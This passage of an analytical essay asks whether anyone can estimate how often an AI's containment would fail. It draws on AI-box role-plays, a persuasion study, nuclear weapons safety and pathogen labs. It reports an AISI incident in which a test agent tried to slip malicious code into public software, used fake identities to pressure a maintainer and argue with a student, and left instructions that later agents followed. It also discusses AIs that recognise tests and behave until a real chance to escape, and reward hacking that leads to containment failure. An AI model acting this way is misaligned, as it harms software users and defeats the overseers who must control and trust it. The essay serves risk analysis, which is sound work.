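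The hopeful view is reasonable for models that cannot yet keep themselves running without their developers. It is a poor basis for confining much more capable ones, because reassuring recaptures are as likely when the limit is one generation of models away as when it is several. Custodians can push the limit back before any escape. They can slow the connections through which weights might leave, keep fewer copies, and agree with data centres in many countries on who will disconnect what, and on whose instructions. Each measure would lower *R* or shorten the delay before the search begins, even if nobody knew how close the limit was.

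## Can anyone know how often an AI's guards would fail?

If nobody can count on recapturing an escaped AI, its custodian needs a very low failure probability, *p*, and good reason to believe that it is low. The easiest way to estimate *p* would be to use a figure from prisons, where guards have long experience with prisoners who want to escape.

### Clever prisoners and their guards

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, defends a similar view. Its writer believed that the AI player wins about half of all gatekeeper role-plays, but thought the world would look different if people could talk their way out of prison so easily. The writer doubted that Yudkowsky, if imprisoned for tax evasion, could persuade a guard to free him within a few hours, although he had done the equivalent in the role-plays. Guards don't seem to release prisoners voluntarily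 very often, even prisoners smarter than they are.

The writer concluded that the games had used the wrong guards, because people who think a lot about strange AI scenarios and readily change their minds in response to arguments make poor gatekeepers. In Tolkien's novel, the hobbits, whose morality is simple and whose wants are modest, resist the Ring better than the wise do. The writer suggested recruiting people like the hobbits, or people trained or selected to keep their beliefs, perhaps prison guards or spies.

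One commenter objected that most prisoners have "puny sticks and carrots". A guard who frees someone will almost certainly suffer for it, so only a large bribe or a serious threat would persuade him, and few prisoners can offer the one or make the other. A fugitive also has to hide for the rest of his life, which ruins most of the plans that might have made him worth helping. Another commenter replied that a real AI's guard would fear arrest too. The role-plays leave this fear out, because the AI player may invent the background to the story, including an assurance that nobody will punish the gatekeeper.

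An AI's guards would face the threat of punishment for helping it escape, as prison guards do, but the AI might have more to offer them. Most prisoners have little to offer a guard, though Guzmán had money for bribes. A capable AI might offer a fortune or a treatment for a dying child. Escape figures also don't show how many prisoners tried to persuade a guard, and few may have tried, so nobody can work out from the figures how often an attempt succeeds.

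### What the role-plays can show

The essay's figure of about half is doubtful. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of very many games. He then added a link to one other victory. Bloom and Multicore also credit Justin Corwin with many wins, so players don't agree on who has won. Tuxedage's own posts from that year report a loss in January, then a win in each role, and two more losses in September. A complete count would be hard because players choose whether to report a game.

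The players also keep their conversations secret. Tuxedage said he would publish his only for an absurd amount of money. One commenter suspected that the players were embarrassed by how weak the winning arguments looked afterwards. Another defended the secrecy, arguing that readers would say a tactic could never have worked on them and forget that the AI player would have used a different one. Someone who had read the record of the game Tuxedage won as the AI confirmed that both players had followed the rules, but outsiders cannot check what persuaded the gatekeeper.

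The players were not a random sample either. Tuxedage charged $300 a game, plus another $450 if he won, and refused to play people he knew. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper he defeated, wanted to play out of curiosity about which arguments could possibly work. Tuxedage also changed Yudkowsky's rules to require the gatekeeper to read and consider each message and look at nothing else during the game.

For these reasons, the games cannot give us a value of *p*, and it is unclear whether their results are too high or too low. A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake than a player does, but a real AI might argue much better than Tuxedage, who recommended writing a script beforehand because the AI player has no time to think. The games do show that an adult who intends to refuse can give in within a few hours. SoundLogic described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out, and later decided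 that releasing it had been a mistake. If a release could not be undone, even a temporary wish to let the AI out would be enough to free it permanently.

### AI persuaders against expert humans

Much better evidence on persuasion now comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person arguing for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

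The researchers gave the human persuaders a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the proposals. The debaters spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

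| Human persuaders | Shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

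Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. A custodian could probably weaken a boxed AI's arguments by limiting the length and speed of its replies,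 but the AI might still argue as well as a champion debater.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Requiring guards to confirm a release after a long delay might therefore help. But the researchers did not measure the effect after a day or a week, and a boxed AI might be able to resume the conversation every morning.

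We can't calculate *p* from these results. The participants had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds, and a 13-point shift of opinion on a policy is very different from a guard breaking the law. But the experiments do undermine the use of the prison rate, because that rate comes from guards whose prisoners were about as persuasive as other people.

### A maintainer who refused

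In July 2026, an AI pressured a person who had the power to refuse it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on cyber-security challenges. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters their developers use to prevent misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to insert malicious code into publicly used software. It created fake identities to press for approval from the software's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept.

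SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent then argued with him from two accounts. Demir did not realise he was dealing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code on an isolated system and using Claude, an AI made by the same company as the agent, to help him evaluate it. The maintainer refused the change.

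Neither man was guarding the agent, which was trying to complete its task, not to escape. A gatekeeper would also know that he was talking to an AI, and might be more suspicious. The case is still useful because it shows that Demir's check worked. He could check the code without relying on anything the agent told him, much as the guard at the front door has not heard the prisoner's story. AISI thought that in several cases the agents had only narrowly failed, and that human vigilance had stopped them where no technical barrier would have.

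One refusal provides almost no statistical evidence. Even if the agent had a 95% chance of success, the maintainer would refuse one time in 20.

### One captive, many guards

The agents' misconduct also varied by model. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

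Anyone who wants to estimate how often guards fail by adding up the experience of many guards needs to know whether their failures are independent. A thousand prison officers deal with thousands of different prisoners, so a trick that one prisoner discovers threatens only a few officers. A developer's guards may all be dealing with copies of the same model, which have the same knowledge and the same skill at arguing. An approach that works on one guard will probably work on others like him, and the copies may be able to pass it on, so the guards' failures would be far from independent.

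A long record without failures can be misleading in these circumstances. Suppose one model in a hundred can persuade a guard to release it in one conversation out of ten, and the other 99 never can. A custodian who has held 20 models, for a million conversations each, has an 82% chance of never having held a dangerous one. Twenty million conversations without an escape would suggest that *p* was tiny, but there would still be a 1% chance that the next model was dangerous, and if it was, it would probably get out on its first day. For predicting what a new model will do, the custodian has only 20 trials, one for each model held.

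### How many trials a low *p* requires

Since no borrowed rate will do, the custodian might try to measure *p* directly. Suppose *n* exposures pass without an escape. On the same assumptions as before, the chance of such a clean record was about e^(−*pn*). Statisticians who want 95% confidence reject any value of *p* that would have made the record less likely than one in 20. The borderline value satisfies

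e^(−*pn*) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if the guards have gone through *n* exposures without a failure, we can be 95% confident that *p*, their chance of failing on any one exposure, is below about 3/*n*. That record alone can't support a stronger conclusion.

The table applies the rule to three values of *p*. At the last value, Britain's escort contractors would have a 99% chance of going a year without losing a prisoner. The final column assumes 14-minute conversations, as in the persuasion experiments, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

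| *p* to demonstrate | Clean trials needed | As escort journeys | As conversations with a human guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days | 4 months' work for one guard |
| 1 in 54,000 (the contractors' actual rate) | About 160,000 | 3 months | 19 years' work |
| 1.7 in 100 million | About 176 million | About 300 years | About 20,000 years' work |

Experiments on people are much too small for this. If all 18,978 of Hackenburg's conversations had been attempts to win over a guard, and every one had failed, they would only have shown that *p* was below about 1 in 6,300. Guards that are programs are easier to test. With 10,000 copies of such a guard, each completing one trial a minute, a developer could run 176 million trials in about 12 days.

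A custodian who deserves to pass the test can also easily fail it. If *p* were exactly 1.7 in 100 million, 176 million trials would produce at least one escape 95% of the time. For a 95% chance of no escapes, *p* would have to be nearly 60 times lower. And if the trials involved a dangerous AI and a real exit, an escape during testing could not be undone either. Testers therefore have to use an exit that only looks real, or a captive too weak to do much harm.

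### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers have faced the same difficulty. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours of operation. A tester running one copy would wait an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years.

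Correcting faults as they appear does not shorten the process enough. Extrapolating from one program's early faults, Butler and Finelli found that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required standard, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so those that remain are rarer and correcting each one achieves less. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long period without failures before they can trust the corrected program. Similarly, a custodian who rewrites the guards' instructions after a scare has probably improved them, but the guards achieved their earlier clean record under the old instructions.

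Engineers have also tried the equivalent of several guards by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions each processed a million inputs. They failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they failed independently. This happened even though the programmers worked separately and nobody was trying to fool the programs, so there is little reason to expect guards to fail independently when one custodian trains them all and one captive studies them.

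Feasible testing also cannot establish that failures are independent when they are this rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing still has about a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure.

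Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody yet had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. They did not claim that the software was unreliable. Likewise, a box may be able to hold an AI indefinitely even if nobody can prove it by testing.

### A captive that can recognise a test

These calculations are optimistic when applied to an AI. Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers can predict a program's reliability only if their test cases are statistically representative of its real use. Unlike an ordinary flight program, a capable AI might try to work out whether it is being tested, and behave well until it had a real chance to leave, as George Blake did when he was a model prisoner before his escape.

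Suppose a custodian thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI will never try to escape, and a 10% chance that it is patient, meaning it wants to leave but recognises every test and behaves. Both kinds of AI would pass every test, so a clean record doesn't help the custodian tell them apart. After 176 million trials, the custodian should still think there is a 10% chance that the AI is patient. The rule of three fails here because *p* is zero during the tests but may not be at a real exit.

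More realistic tests can restore some of the rule's value. If a patient AI mistook one test in 1,000 for a real opportunity, and tried to escape when it did, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. Making tests realistic is therefore more useful than repeating unrealistic ones, but a custodian can't easily tell how often the AI is fooled.

The AISI incident gives a little evidence about whether present models consider that they might be in a test. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, in its recorded reasoning, at first treated the internet as a possible simulation and later concluded that the website it was attacking was probably real. It carried on anyway. AISI found the evidence mixed and could not say when, if ever, the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent misbehaved under both beliefs, so it was not a patient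 captive, but a patient captive would need the same ability to look for signs of a test.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A custodian who can't demonstrate a low *p* by testing may argue for one from the design of the box. The argument might have a flaw, and the calculated risk then means little. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using safety arguments about particle colliders as an example. Applied to a box, their formula is

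P(escape) = P(escape | sound) × P(sound) + P(escape | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument.

Suppose the argument puts the total chance of escape at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of escape if it does. The possible flaw adds one in 10,000 to the custodian's risk, making the real risk about a hundred times the calculated one. Improving the design until the calculation gave one in a billion would hardly change the total, but having other people look for flaws in the argument might.

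AISI misjudged a risk in this way. It had decided that the risk of giving earlier models internet access was acceptable, and it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

The formula gives the total risk, not the risk of each exposure. That total stays below 1% if the first term is negligible and the chance of a flaw serious enough to let the AI out is less than 1%. People can hope to be that confident in an argument, even though they could never observe a *p* of 1.7 in 100 million. But the chance of a flaw is itself a matter of judgement, and the people who wrote the argument are poorly placed to estimate it.

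### A simulation with assumed inputs

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) tried to calculate the risk by simulation in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, starting from the attack on Hugging Face. They divided such an incident into five stages: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, gets past its containment, obtains working credentials, keeps its access long enough to act, and avoids detection until it has affected somebody outside. The simulation counts an incident only if all five happen. In the terms used for prisons and boxes, such an incident is an outside action, not an escape, so even an accurate result would not be an estimate of *p*.

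They ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of four sets of security controls:

| Controls | Simulated incidents |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.498% |
| Strong network isolation, otherwise weak | 1.868% |
| Strong monitoring, otherwise weak | 1.093% |
| Strong throughout | 0.301% |

The three decimal places reflect only the number of runs. Ozer and his co-authors chose, rather than measured, the distributions for the agent's capability, the difficulty of its task and the strength of each control. They also chose the equations that turn these into probabilities. They say so, and warn readers not to treat the percentages as forecasts.

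They place more weight on the order of the results. To test it, they varied every coefficient at random by up to 25% and repeated the simulation 300 times. Strong controls throughout always gave the fewest incidents. This check proves little, because a stronger control can only reduce the risk in their equations, and changing a coefficient by 25% never reverses its effect. The best-protected system was therefore bound to have the fewest incidents, apart from chance variation between runs. Capability likewise has the strongest influence on the results because it appears in four of the five equations.

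Ozer and colleagues also admit that the model may understate failures with a common cause, such as one mistake that weakens isolation, credentials and monitoring together. For example, if there were a one-in-ten chance that such a mistake had made the strong controls as bad as the weak ones, their figures imply that the simulated rate would rise from 0.301% to about 0.52%. Nobody has measured how often developers make such mistakes.

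Barrett and Baum (2016) had been more cautious in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce an accident. In their tree, a catastrophe required six conditions, including the failure of containment. They put no probabilities on the conditions because many were too uncertain. A custodian can still use the tree to see which failures have to coincide, and Barrett and Baum thought it could also help people decide which earlier events to watch for.

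### What near misses can add

Near misses are earlier events of this kind, and they happen much more often than escapes, but counting them does not get round the rule of three. Suppose *k* out of *n* exposures are near misses and none is an escape. Near misses then make up about *k*/*n* of all exposures, and by the rule of three, up to about 3/*k* of them might turn into escapes. Multiplying the two gives 3/*n*, the same upper limit on the escape rate that the clean record gives without the near misses.

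To do better, a custodian needs separate evidence of how likely a near miss is to become an escape. Prison managers have enough breaches and escapes to compare the two. The custodian of an AI that has never escaped can only examine the barrier that held and test it on its own. If an escape requires two barriers to fail, and each has withstood 3,000 mock attacks, each probably fails less than one time in 1,000. If the barriers also fail independently, both will fail together less than about one time in a million. That estimate takes 6,000 trials instead of three million. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because the estimate depends on the barriers being independent, which the trials did not test.

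The number of near misses recorded, like the number of smuggled phones found, depends on how well people look. The agents in the AISI incident began misbehaving on 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July because of a general security alarm. It has since started checking old evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed. A year with no recorded near misses could mean that the confinement is secure, that the AI is waiting for a better chance to escape, or that the monitoring is poor.

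Near misses are more useful for finding faults than for estimating *p*. AISI learned that it needed monitoring that could block an agent mid-evaluation, and that some of its instructions had misled agents into believing they had to exceed the task's limits to solve it. It could start correcting both problems without knowing how likely the next agent was to succeed.

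## How are things guarded whose release cannot be undone?

An AI's custodian would need a failure probability too low to measure, as some earlier custodians have. Governments have guarded nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens for decades, and around 1970 NASA tried to protect the Earth from any germs its astronauts might bring back from the Moon. All of these custodians had breaches, most of which did limited harm. For an AI's custodian, it matters whether the harm was limited by a barrier that held, by recapture or by luck. A barrier that held might hold again, but recapturing an AI may be impossible, and luck can't be relied on.

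### A limit for accidental explosions

Until the late 1950s, American crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports more than 35 accidents and incidents with US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1960, but the early ones could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Designers then began to seal the material inside the weapon, which made it quicker to use. After that, safety depended on switches that kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

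Officials had to decide how small the chance of an accidental explosion should be. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept such accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs. A second study estimated that if crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft, the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off would be 1 in 5 per decade. That is about 1 in 45 a year, roughly 2,200 times the recommended limit.

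The second study also expected an atomic bomb to go off within the decade. None did, so some part of its analysis was too pessimistic. But the lack of explosions does not refute its estimate of a one in five chance per decade for hydrogen bombs. At that rate, the chance of thirty years without an explosion is about half.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the risk of accidental nuclear explosions that American designers still essentially follow. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces his letter. Before anyone sends the signal that prepares a bomb for use, the chance that faulty components set it off must not exceed one in a billion over the bomb's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each accident. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion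 must also be below one in a million.

Before this, agencies had quoted figures without making clear whether they meant one weapon or all of them, or one year or a lifetime. If 10,000 weapons each only just met Walske's limit for normal conditions, the chance that at least one would ever go off in those conditions would be about 1 in 100,000, roughly 10,000 times the chance for a single weapon.

### One switch at Goldsboro

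On 24 January 1961, seven years before Walske's letter, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons laboratory where Weaver also works, later reviewed the four safety mechanisms on the bomb that had come closer to exploding. The Los Angeles Times article *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarises his memo. One mechanism gave no protection in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch in the "safe" position, kept the bomb from going off.

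The second bomb's parachute did not open, so a timer never started the battery the bomb needed to explode. The same kind of switch that had stayed in the safe position in the first bomb was turned to "armed" by the impact in the second, though the impact also broke the contacts inside it, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

It is hard to say whether a barrier or luck saved North Carolina. The first bomb's switch worked as its designers intended. But Jones pointed out that shorted wires or human error had left the same kind of switch on during several other flights. If that happened on one flight in a thousand (an invented figure), a crash like Goldsboro's would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion, a thousand times the chance Walske later allowed.

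The mechanisms were also less independent than their number suggests. Some were there to detect whether a crew had really dropped the bomb, but a bomb falling out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose.

### Designing for accidents nobody foresaw

Sandia's engineers soon found they could not check Walske's limits by counting accidents, because there had been too few. Instead they studied how parts behaved when burned or crushed, and the results shocked them. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers filled a room with burned boards to show managers and visiting officials.

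The design they developed has four principles:

- **Isolation.** A barrier around the parts needed for an explosion keeps out stray electricity.
- **Incompatibility.** The only way through the barrier is a switch called a strong link, which opens when it receives one complex pattern of pulses. Nothing in a crash or a thunderstorm is likely to produce that pattern. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently, and the right one is not stored in the weapon.
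- **Inoperability.** A fire hot enough will eventually destroy any barrier. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails at a lower temperature than the barrier does.
- **Independence.** Designers nest several sets of protections inside one another and try to keep them from failing for the same reason.

The weak link spares engineers from having to foresee every accident, because the bomb stops working before the barrier fails, whatever starts the fire. An AI's custodian could apply the same idea by encrypting the weights and keeping the key in hardware that erases it when tampered with. A thief who forced the hardware open would then have a useless file. But this would not protect the weights while the AI was running, because the machine needs them in readable form to run it.

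The new design spread slowly. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not show how unsafe some existing weapons were. Senior officials concluded that they could study the matter further and improve the stockpile gradually, since no weapon had gone off by accident. Four types of weapon needed urgent attention, and a Sandia history written in 1987 still listed them as a concern. By 1990, two decades after the engineers had recommended the design, only half the stockpile had it.

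Money was one reason for the delay, and another was that any safety device might stop a weapon from working in a war. The armed forces wanted weapons that would always work on command and never otherwise, but they often gave priority to working on command. An AI developer would have a similar conflict, because restrictions that make an AI safer usually make it less useful to customers.

Removing weapons from danger was quicker. In 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain, and in 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. Both accidents scattered radioactive material but caused no nuclear explosion. The day after the Thule crash, the United States permanently ended the programme that had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. This greatly reduced the number of bombs likely to be in a crash, though it did not make the bombs themselves any safer.

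### Locks that a guard cannot open

These measures guard against accidents, but in the early 1960s American officials also worried about the people in charge of the weapons, especially those stationed with allied forces in Europe. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all of NATO's nuclear weapons, whether American or allied forces held them. An attached memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed what such a lock might guard against: one psychotic individual, a breach of American legal control, unauthorised use by soldiers in a crisis, and seizure by a group or a foreign power.

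Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop the lone individual and would deter the soldiers. They could not fully protect a seized weapon, because the thieves would have time to work around the lock. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tampered with it. Some American weapons now have a system that does roughly this by automatically wrecking critical parts.

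People who know the modern locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, claim that they are very hard to defeat. *What is a PAL?* quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. But according to the same page, little about how the locks work is public, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

The lock makes a weapon's security depend less on the guard's loyalty. If the officer beside the weapon does not know the code, nobody can gain use of it by bribing, threatening or persuading him. This extends the idea of the front-door guard in the Eclipse Phase discussion, because the person who is easiest to reach does not have the code. Whoever holds the code must still be trusted. Wiesner noted that commanders at any level could hold it, and that giving it to the officer in the field would restore the situation that existed before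 the lock.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a mistake or unauthorised act by the other. The department first checks their background, health and personnel file, and reassesses them periodically. It also stages mock attacks to test the guards. Even with these precautions, the department plans for recapture, requiring guards to do whatever is necessary to regain control of a weapon if attackers get through.

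### Four missed checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a bomber flew from Minot air base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that everyone involved believed were in storage. The missiles it carried were supposed to have had their warheads removed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that Minot's staff had decided to send a different rack of missiles from the one originally planned, but their daily working documents still listed the original rack, whose warheads nobody had removed.

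Four groups, starting with the one that opened the store, should each have checked what the missiles contained, and none did so properly. The navigator checked only one missile, on the rack that was harmless. The aircraft then stood at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, before a crew that had come to unload it made the check correctly and found the warheads.

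The four failures at Minot were not independent, because all four groups had received the same wrong schedule and had no reason to expect a warhead. The procedures had also decayed over the years. To save time, crews had started connecting the trailer during the first check. Minot had once marked harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper. Staff no longer signed for each weapon by serial number when they passed it on. Inspectors had not noticed the changes, and the Defense Department had been receiving credible warnings for at least ten years that attention to nuclear work was declining.

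Minot is a fairly clear case of a hardware barrier holding after the people had failed, although nobody was trying to get past it. Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, found that the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, and that the codes were still secure. In an emergency the crew could have dropped the missiles, but only unarmed.

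The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) bars any operation on a nuclear explosive until evaluators have finished their review and staff have closed any finding that the work falls short of a safety standard. A similar rule might have delayed OpenAI's return to cyber testing before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Pathogens, which copy themselves

A lost or stolen bomb does not make more bombs, so a longer search does not add to the number that must be found. After the Palomares crash in 1966, for example, one bomb lay on the seabed until searchers recovered it in April. A pathogen is more like an AI in this respect, since one infected person can infect others. The *R* in the earlier calculation, the number of new copies each copy makes, is the same quantity that epidemiologists use for infections.

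Pathogen laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, which specify equipment and practices but set no limit like Walske's on the chance of escape. Breaches are fairly common. American laboratories sent 639 reports of possible releases to the Centers for Disease Control between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Only 11 involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or passed the infection on. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a worldwide study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 and attributed 69.3% of them to procedural errors by staff.

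*Technology Advances, High-Risk Research, and a Safe Way Forward* argues that the absence of laboratory-acquired disease and serious breaches is evidence that America's modern high-containment laboratories are safe. The 11 infections cast doubt on this, although some may have happened in less secure laboratories. They are also too few to show that infections rarely spread. Even if nearly one infection in four led to another case, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 11 did. Many of the pathogens under American control, such as anthrax, hardly ever pass from person to person anyway.

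*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found that no earlier list of such exposures was complete, at least partly because laboratories report their own accidents.

### Outbreaks that tracing ended

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, though investigators never settled how it had reached her. Her mother also caught the disease and survived. Health officials traced, isolated and vaccinated the two women's contacts, and nobody else fell ill. Vaccination helped a great deal because it can prevent smallpox even a few days after exposure.

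The virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, escaped from laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. In each of the first two escapes, it infected one researcher and spread no further. In Beijing, it spread from laboratory workers to other people, including one worker's mother, who died. Nine people fell ill before the authorities stopped the outbreak by isolating patients and quarantining hundreds of contacts.

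These were real recaptures of something that copies itself, and SARS was recaptured without a vaccine. But SARS patients were most infectious when they were already visibly ill, so isolating the sick removed most of the danger. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, point out that the virus behind COVID-19 and some strains of influenza often spread from people who have no symptoms, or none yet.

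Cohen and colleagues simulated what would happen in a community of 1,000 people if a laboratory worker caught a virus like the early COVID-19 virus. At the start, each case infected about two others on average. With no routine testing of staff, the infection reached 50 or more people within 100 days in 42% of simulations.

| Routine tests of laboratory staff | Chance of 50 or more infections |
|---|---|
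| None | 42% |
| Once a week | 20–30% |
| Twice a week | 16–24% |
| Five times a week | 12–19% |

The lower figure in each range assumes a more sensitive test and one day, not two, between the test and isolation. Early detection helps a lot, but even frequent testing leaves a higher chance of a large outbreak than any nuclear engineer would accept for a bomb. According to Cohen and colleagues, high-containment laboratories do not normally test staff who have no symptoms. An escaped AI that ran without drawing attention would be like an infected person without symptoms, but even harder to detect, since nobody has a test for an unknown copy on an unknown machine.

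### An influenza that nobody recalled

In 1977, H1N1 influenza, which had not circulated among people for about twenty years, reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Tracing did not end the epidemic. The strain was almost identical genetically to strains from about 1950. It had probably spent the intervening years in a freezer, because a virus passing from host to host would have changed much more.

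How the 1977 H1N1 virus got out is disputed. Opponents of risky influenza research often cite the epidemic as a laboratory accident. Rozo and Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), replied that the virus may instead have come from a vaccine trial that went wrong. The answer matters for estimating how often laboratories leak, but in either case people had probably released a virus they could not take back. Its descendants caused seasonal influenza until 2009, when a different H1N1 virus displaced them.

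The epidemic was fairly mild, mainly because people over about 25 happened to have some immunity from exposure to similar strains in childhood.

### How often do laboratories leak?

Estimates of the rate differ enormously. Cohen and colleagues cite Klotz, who used reports of releases between 2003 and 2017 to arrive at about 0.003 releases per laboratory per year. At that time 14 laboratories were working on bird influenza viruses that researchers had altered to spread through the air between mammals. Klotz put the chance that at least one of them would release a virus into the community within five years at 15.8%, and the chance of a pandemic at about 2.5%. (The rate looks rounded up, as exactly 0.003 would give 19%.)

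In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported most research on dangerous pathogens but not the creation of new ones that could cause a pandemic. They estimated that such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who did such research, started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, he concluded that a pandemic would occur once in 33 billion years.

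Fouchier was right that an average for many laboratories may overstate the risk at an unusually careful one. But his figure is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and nothing anyone has observed could support a difference that large. The difference rests on his argument about the precautions. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that this argument is flawed, and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is correct if it is. By Ord and his co-authors' reasoning about flawed safety arguments, the yearly chance of a pandemic is then about 1 in 10 million, or 3,300 times Fouchier's figure.

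The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific made a long assessment for the American government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives its result as a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1%, a 50-fold range, that an accident in American research of this kind would start a pandemic. Two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. An AI's custodian who wanted to use an escape rate from pathogen laboratories would first have to choose between figures that experts have failed to reconcile.

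### Fewer places to guard

After smallpox was eradicated, the World Health Organization persuaded laboratories to destroy their stocks of the virus or hand them over. Since the 1980s only two places have officially held it, one in the United States and one in Russia. Reducing the number of sites lowers the risk of a release even when nobody knows the rate of escape. If Klotz's rate of 0.003 releases per laboratory per year applied everywhere, 14 laboratories would have a release about every 24 years on average, and two would have one about every 170 years.

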